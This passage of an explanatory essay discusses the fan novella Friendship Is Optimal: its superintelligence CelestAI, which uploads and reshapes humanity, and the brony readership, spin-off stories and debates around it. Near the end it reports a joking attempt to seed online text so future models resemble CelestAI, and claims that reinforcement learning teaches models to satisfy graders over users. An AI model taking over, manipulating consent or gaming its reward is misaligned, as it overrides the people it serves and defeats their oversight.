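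A shard could easily turn into that screen. If a baker uploaded and wanted praise, CelestAI would design customers who loved her muffins. If she wanted to earn the praise, CelestAI would give her fussy customers and a rival across the street, so she wouldn't be stuck with Sugar Belle's false smiles. Her customers would have minds of their own and might sincerely prefer the rival. Still, Branwen thinks happiness needs a goal that "comes from within but is tested against without", and in a shard CelestAI also designs the outside world. Only other people from Earth could give the baker an independent opinion, and CelestAI decides when she meets them.

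Branwen also notices how Equestria treats its neighbours. Griffons who hate each other and dragons who always guard against betrayal look down on the ponies as soft, yet friendship gradually spreads into their cultures. Twilight's school of friendship speeds this up by enrolling their leaders' children. Anyone who fights Equestria loses faster, because the ponies respond by making friends.

CelestAI wins over humanity much as Equestria wins over the dragons. Terrorists attempt suicide bombings at Equestria Experience centers in Afghanistan, to no effect, while ordinary people keep leaving because life in CelestAI's Equestria is nicer. But a dragon who befriends Equestria remains a dragon and can still go home, whereas CelestAI's converts become ponies and their old country becomes part of the computer.

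Most of Branwen's examples come from seasons Iceman could not have seen. Sugar Belle's village appears in the fifth season, and Twilight's school came later. Iceman could draw on the first two seasons, which included cutie marks, farms and shops, and at least one contest over work. Two travelling salesmen bring a cider-making machine to Ponyville and challenge the Apple family, who make their cider by hand. The writers side with the family, though Branwen suspects most viewers find the case for the machine stronger.

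### Whether another setting would have done

One worry was that readers who weren't fans of the show would miss what made the story fun. The LessWrong commenter who saw little of Princess Celestia in CelestAI replied that the story has the same appeal as *The Sims*, a game about running simulated people's lives, or *World of Warcraft*, an online fantasy game in which players go on quests to improve their characters. To the commenter, Iceman seemed to have written for a general audience rather than for pony fans, and the ponies helped mainly by making the paradise "someone else's wish fulfillment".

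Much of what the story needed could have come from other settings. The points, badges and quests come from online games, and a character in the prologue compares Equestria Online with *World of Warcraft*. Any game world could have supplied landscapes that a program controls, and plenty of fantasy settings have magic weather. Talking badgers would have worked as the strange body, though elves might have been a poor choice because too many readers would have liked to become one.

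Cutie marks would be harder to replace. *World of Warcraft* has a limited number of classes, such as warriors and priests, and a class describes a character's abilities more than what would make her happy. The friendship lessons would be even harder to replace, because they depend on a ruler who sends a pupil out to make friends, as Princess Celestia does.

Hofvarpnir's earlier game, *The Fall of Asgard*, suggests what would have happened without friendship. In Norse myth, the warriors in Odin's hall fight each other every day, recover, and feast together in the evening. An AI built for that game could have satisfied values through battle and mead, and healed people at least as well as CelestAI does. Some people would have emigrated gladly, but most would have seen at once what was wrong with that life, so an AI that needed everyone's consent would have had a much harder time getting it.

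## The adult fandom, in the plot and as readers

Hasbro expected girls, some boys and some mothers to watch *Friendship Is Magic*, but not men in their twenties. Soon after the series began in October 2010, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board with a strongly masculine culture, were trading pony jokes and arguing about the show. Some disliked it, but many vehemently supported it, according to Grinnell College's *brony fandom*, a page on the subculture. Gilbert (2015) traces the name "brony" to the same board. It combines "bro" and "pony", and people used it mockingly before the fans adopted it.

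Adults had liked children's programmes before, but Buckingham (2021), in *Adult fans, children's culture*, observes that the usual examples, such as Disney films, *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*, were meant to entertain whole families. Bronies had picked a series for small girls, which the press found odd enough to report on countless times. There are also at least two full-length documentaries about them. Fans of the later seasons say the series has the psychological complexity of good adult television, and some academic studies suggest that it changed to take account of its adult male fans. The later seasons may explain why these fans stayed, but can't explain why they started watching, since the first bronies had only the first season to go on.

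The fans also counted themselves in an online survey called the Herd Census. Horse Nation's *Online 'Brony Herd Census' Reveals Facts, Stats* (2013) reported that more than 20,000 people took part in the 2013 edition. Their mean age was 20 and their median age 19, so about half of these "adult" fans were 19 or younger. Equestria Daily's *herd census 2014 released* (2014) gave a mean of 20.88 a year later. The mean rose by less than the full year it would have if the same people had answered again, so younger fans were probably still arriving. Men made up 81% of the fandom, a share that was slowly falling, and 58% of bronies lived in the United States.

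People chose whether to answer the census, so it is a better guide to what bronies were like than to how many there were. But psychologists who studied the fandom for eight years found similar results. In *Meet the Bronies*, Edwards, Chadborn and colleagues describe an audience that was roughly 80% male and mostly between 14 and 24.

In a 2018 study cited by the encyclopedia article *My Little Pony*, 39% of the bronies surveyed said they read fan fiction almost daily, and 8.6% said they often wrote it. FIMFiction's 150,000 stories accumulated over many years, and the archive must have been much smaller when Iceman's novella appeared there in 2012. But the fandom was growing very fast that year, and its daily readers probably outnumbered its regular writers by several to one.

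### Why fans could add to it

In *MLP*, Branwen calls the series "accidentally optimized for fandom". Its animators made up for tight limits with clean lines and bright pastel colours, a style that a reasonably skilled amateur can match. But Daniel Ingram wrote the songs so well that fans saw little to add, and they have produced far less music than art. Branwen contrasts this with Touhou, a series of Japanese shooting games whose catchy but rather bare melodies fans have rearranged many thousands of times. Hasbro's stricter enforcement of copyright may also explain some of the difference.

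This theory fits pictures and music better than stories. Branwen concedes that the quality of an original work doesn't seem to predict how much fan fiction people write about it. A large cast and a world with many half-described places probably matter more. Branwen's example is *Culhwch and Olwen*, a medieval Welsh tale with long lists of heroes and feats that it never explains, each of which a storyteller could turn into another tale. Ponyville has many similarly unexplained ponies, including a unicorn called Lyra, whom fans gave an obsession with humans.

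Hasbro also tolerated most of this and to some extent encouraged it, although American companies tend to guard their characters closely. More than one person who worked on the show had been a fan first. Hasbro's tolerance was useful to Iceman, who put the company in the story and had it pay for the AI that ends the world.

### The market in the plot

In the novella, Hasbro is keen to cash in on what TV Tropes calls "a very unexpected demographic", and the real Hasbro had just gained one in mid-2011, when the story opens. The contract would make little sense without bronies. A company selling to girls aged 3 to 11 might order a small, cheap game, but it would be unlikely to hire a studio known for a violent shooter and a leading AI researcher. Adults and older teenagers have their own computers and money, and many hours to spend in an online world.

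Adult players can also give the consent CelestAI needs before it uploads anyone. With adults playing, Iceman can let the consent rule seem reasonable for a while, whereas it would have looked like a sham from the first chapter if only small children played the game. Bronies needed little persuading that Equestria would be a nice place to live. CelestAI starts with people who already like what it offers, and it is much more capable by the time it has to deal with someone like Lars, who thinks ponies are girlish.

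David is close to the typical brony in the surveys. Gilbert describes bronies as largely male, single and educated, and David is a lonely young man who has had no luck dating in college. If the game's early players resembled the people who answered the census, there were about four men for every woman. Most of the men who wanted a girlfriend in Equestria could then have found one only among the ponies CelestAI made, and Butterscotch is the kind of pony they would have wanted.

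The fandom matters less as the plot goes on. CelestAI needs bronies to get built and to find its first willing players, but after that it can draw in almost anyone. The terminally ill have stronger reasons to upload than liking the show, and the last holdouts on Earth face empty shops and missing neighbours.

### Ponies on LessWrong

Outside the story, bronies were readers whom LessWrong's essays on AI would probably never have reached. LessWrong's regular readers were already used to fan fiction. Yudkowsky had been publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long novel in which a scientifically minded Harry shows readers how to reason. Its comic extras include a pony scene.

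Some LessWrong members were bronies. One of them asked the site for help with a pony story, and defended the request by saying that at least as many people would care about it as about a notice for a regional meet-up. In the planned story, Twilight has become an alicorn, learns that she is now immortal, and wants to offer immortality to every pony. Princess Celestia objects, but the writer could not think of a good argument for her to make.

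The writer had already dealt with the obvious objections. The spell would work only a few times a year, but each new alicorn could cast it too. If every alicorn changed three ponies a year, the number of alicorns would quadruple each year, and one alicorn would lead to more than a billion in fifteen years. Overpopulation was harder to answer, and the writer suggested limiting births among ponies who wanted the change. One commenter replied that Equestria was already in constant danger of extinction, with something as powerful as a rogue AI turning up every year, and that a million more ponies with godlike magic would make it worse. Another was writing a similar story, *Mortal*, in which Twilight must choose between Princess Celestia and Rainbow Dash. A third declared this a genre and named it "transponyism", after transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing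 and other human limits.

The thread was posted after the novella, so it can't show how many bronies were on the site when Iceman was writing, and the novella may have encouraged the fashion. The thread does show that the two interests fitted together well, because an argument about who should get to live for ever is easier to enjoy when the characters having it are ponies.

Most bronies, however, had never read LessWrong. They knew who Princess Celestia was but not what an optimizer was. Bukal's advice to try the draft on some of them therefore also concerned the readers Iceman could gain. LessWrong members already knew that a superintelligence might take its instructions too literally, but a brony who came for the ponies might first encounter the idea in the novella.

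Nobody seems to have counted how many bronies became worried about AI after reading the story. Its fame is also limited. One admirer who mentions it at academic AI conferences reports getting puzzled looks.

### Utopia or horror

According to *MLP*, the novella split readers almost evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction, Branwen writes, was that the story's world "would be hell, but it's better than our world today".

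The apparent contradiction makes sense if the reader has two comparisons in mind. CelestAI's Equestria is better than Earth as it is, since it has no hunger or disease and nobody dies there without wanting to, but it is worse than what a superintelligence could have done for people if given a better goal. A commenter on LessWrong instead compared CelestAI with other things AI might do to us and decided it would be a fairly good result: "I could live with CelestAI." People who expect AI to go well will find the story more frightening than people who expect it to kill everyone.

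TV Tropes lists the happiest readers under "Misaimed Fandom", its term for people who admire a work for something its author meant as a warning. By that account, they mistook cosmic horror for wish fulfilment. But lonely and dying people do get what they want in the story, and Iceman describes their pleasure without irony, so a reader who would accept David's bargain may understand its terms perfectly well.

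Some of the disagreement is about whether David survives. The Eldraeverse forum post mentions, with some impatience, readers in the story's comments who believe that personal identity depends on continuity. On their view, a person lasts only as long as the same body or stream of experience continues unbroken. Uploading destroys the body, so David dies, and Light Sparks is somebody new who remembers being him. CelestAI would then have killed almost the whole human race, with the agreement of people who misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Other readers think a person is a pattern, so whoever has David's memories and character is David. They can be happy when he wakes up as a unicorn, but they still have to think about the aliens, and about Lars, who woke up as himself and then let CelestAI edit him.

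### The Optimalverse

Other writers also explored these questions in stories. Ponyfeather Publishing wanted to collect the most important ones, so it asked Iceman and the Optimalverse group on FIMFiction for advice. According to *Ponyfeather Publishing Release*, nearly all the suggestions were novels, including Eakin's *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*, pjabrony's *Spiraling Upwards* and Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens*. None would fit in a single volume with much else, so the press chose shorter pieces by more authors, including a two-page poem.

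Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens* is the novel that Branwen mentions alongside Iceman's original. The title is Latin for "heaven is terrifying", which allows both sides of the readers' quarrel to be right, since a place can be heaven and still be frightening. TV Tropes recommends a fan song with the same title in English, an eerie but soothing electronic track. The novel's length also suits its subject. Iceman fits the emptying of Earth and the conquest of other galaxies into a short novella, which leaves little room to show what an endless life would be like from day to day.

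*Always Say No*, by Defoloce, takes place on Earth after most people have uploaded and civilization has all but collapsed. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI recruits Greg, a former American soldier, to reach people who have become willing to upload. Iceman's novella passes quickly over the years in which life gets worse for the people who remain. Defoloce sets the story in those years and adds a practical problem that Iceman mostly leaves out, which is that someone may agree to upload but be far from anywhere that can do it. CelestAI needs someone to reach these people in person, and Greg is useful to it only while he remains human.

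Ponyfeather normally sets its books in a classic typeface to match the old-fashioned Equestria of the series. For *Badge Granted*, the editor switched the headings to a plain modern typeface because even the stories that take place entirely in Equestria are really set inside a computer. Several stories needed special layouts for the on-screen achievement messages that gave the anthology its name, and one has pages of chatroom dialogue.

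### Ponies and paperclips

Iceman returned to CelestAI in a comment on Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a story about an AI that grows out of the machine learning of 2022 and takes over very quickly. The narrator gradually stops using the AI's technical name and calls it Clippy, LessWrong's nickname for the machine that turns everything into paperclips. *Clippy²*, a forum post about the story, notes that the story's world has already suffered a "FluttershAI incident", evidently an accident with an AI modelled on Fluttershy.

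In his comment, Iceman called Clippy "an amusing fiction" and argued that a CelestAI is much more likely. He reasoned that people write more about *Friendship Is Magic* than about paperclips, so an AI trained on internet text will have seen more about the show. He also argued that more people would try to build a CelestAI, because some would like to live with one and nobody wants a universe of paperclips.

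The comment is largely a joke, and its intended readers seem to include machines. It opens by reminding everyone of "essential truths", repeats its main claim several times in slightly different words, and gives the web address of the novella. Further down the thread, someone offers episode transcripts to any reader who can't process videos yet. If language models learn from whatever people post, writing about CelestAI might make a future model a little more like CelestAI. One person replied to congratulate Iceman on saving humankind and promised to send some bits once everyone had uploaded. Another reply came from someone whom the comment had finally persuaded to read the novella.

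Taken seriously, the first half of the argument is weak. Reading a great deal about ponies would teach a model about them, but wouldn't make them its goal. Paperclips were only an example of a goal that nobody would have chosen, and there are vastly more such goals than ones involving ponies. The second half is stronger, because people do try to build what they like. The novella shows how that can go wrong, since Hanna loved ponies and built almost exactly what she intended.

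### Iceman's reassessment

Iceman later changed his mind about the danger. In a November 2023 post, he wrote that he was proud of the story but now considered it science fiction, arguing that trained models have no utility function and are not agents. A language model learns to continue text, and in his view nothing inside it ranks possible futures as CelestAI does.

Much depends on how developers train the model. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, points to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The essay argues that such methods find actions that maximize an objective "by any means available", and that researchers who worked with them before language models became dominant have seen this happen. A system like this is much closer to CelestAI than to a program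 that continues text.

Iceman's claim that trained models are not agents is out of date, because developers have since used reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. Such training can also teach a model to satisfy its grader instead of its users. These agents still lacked CelestAI's independence in June 2026, when the computer scientist Zitong Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that no current model could be told only to develop a superintelligence and work out the steps alone. That may change, since chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted, that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".
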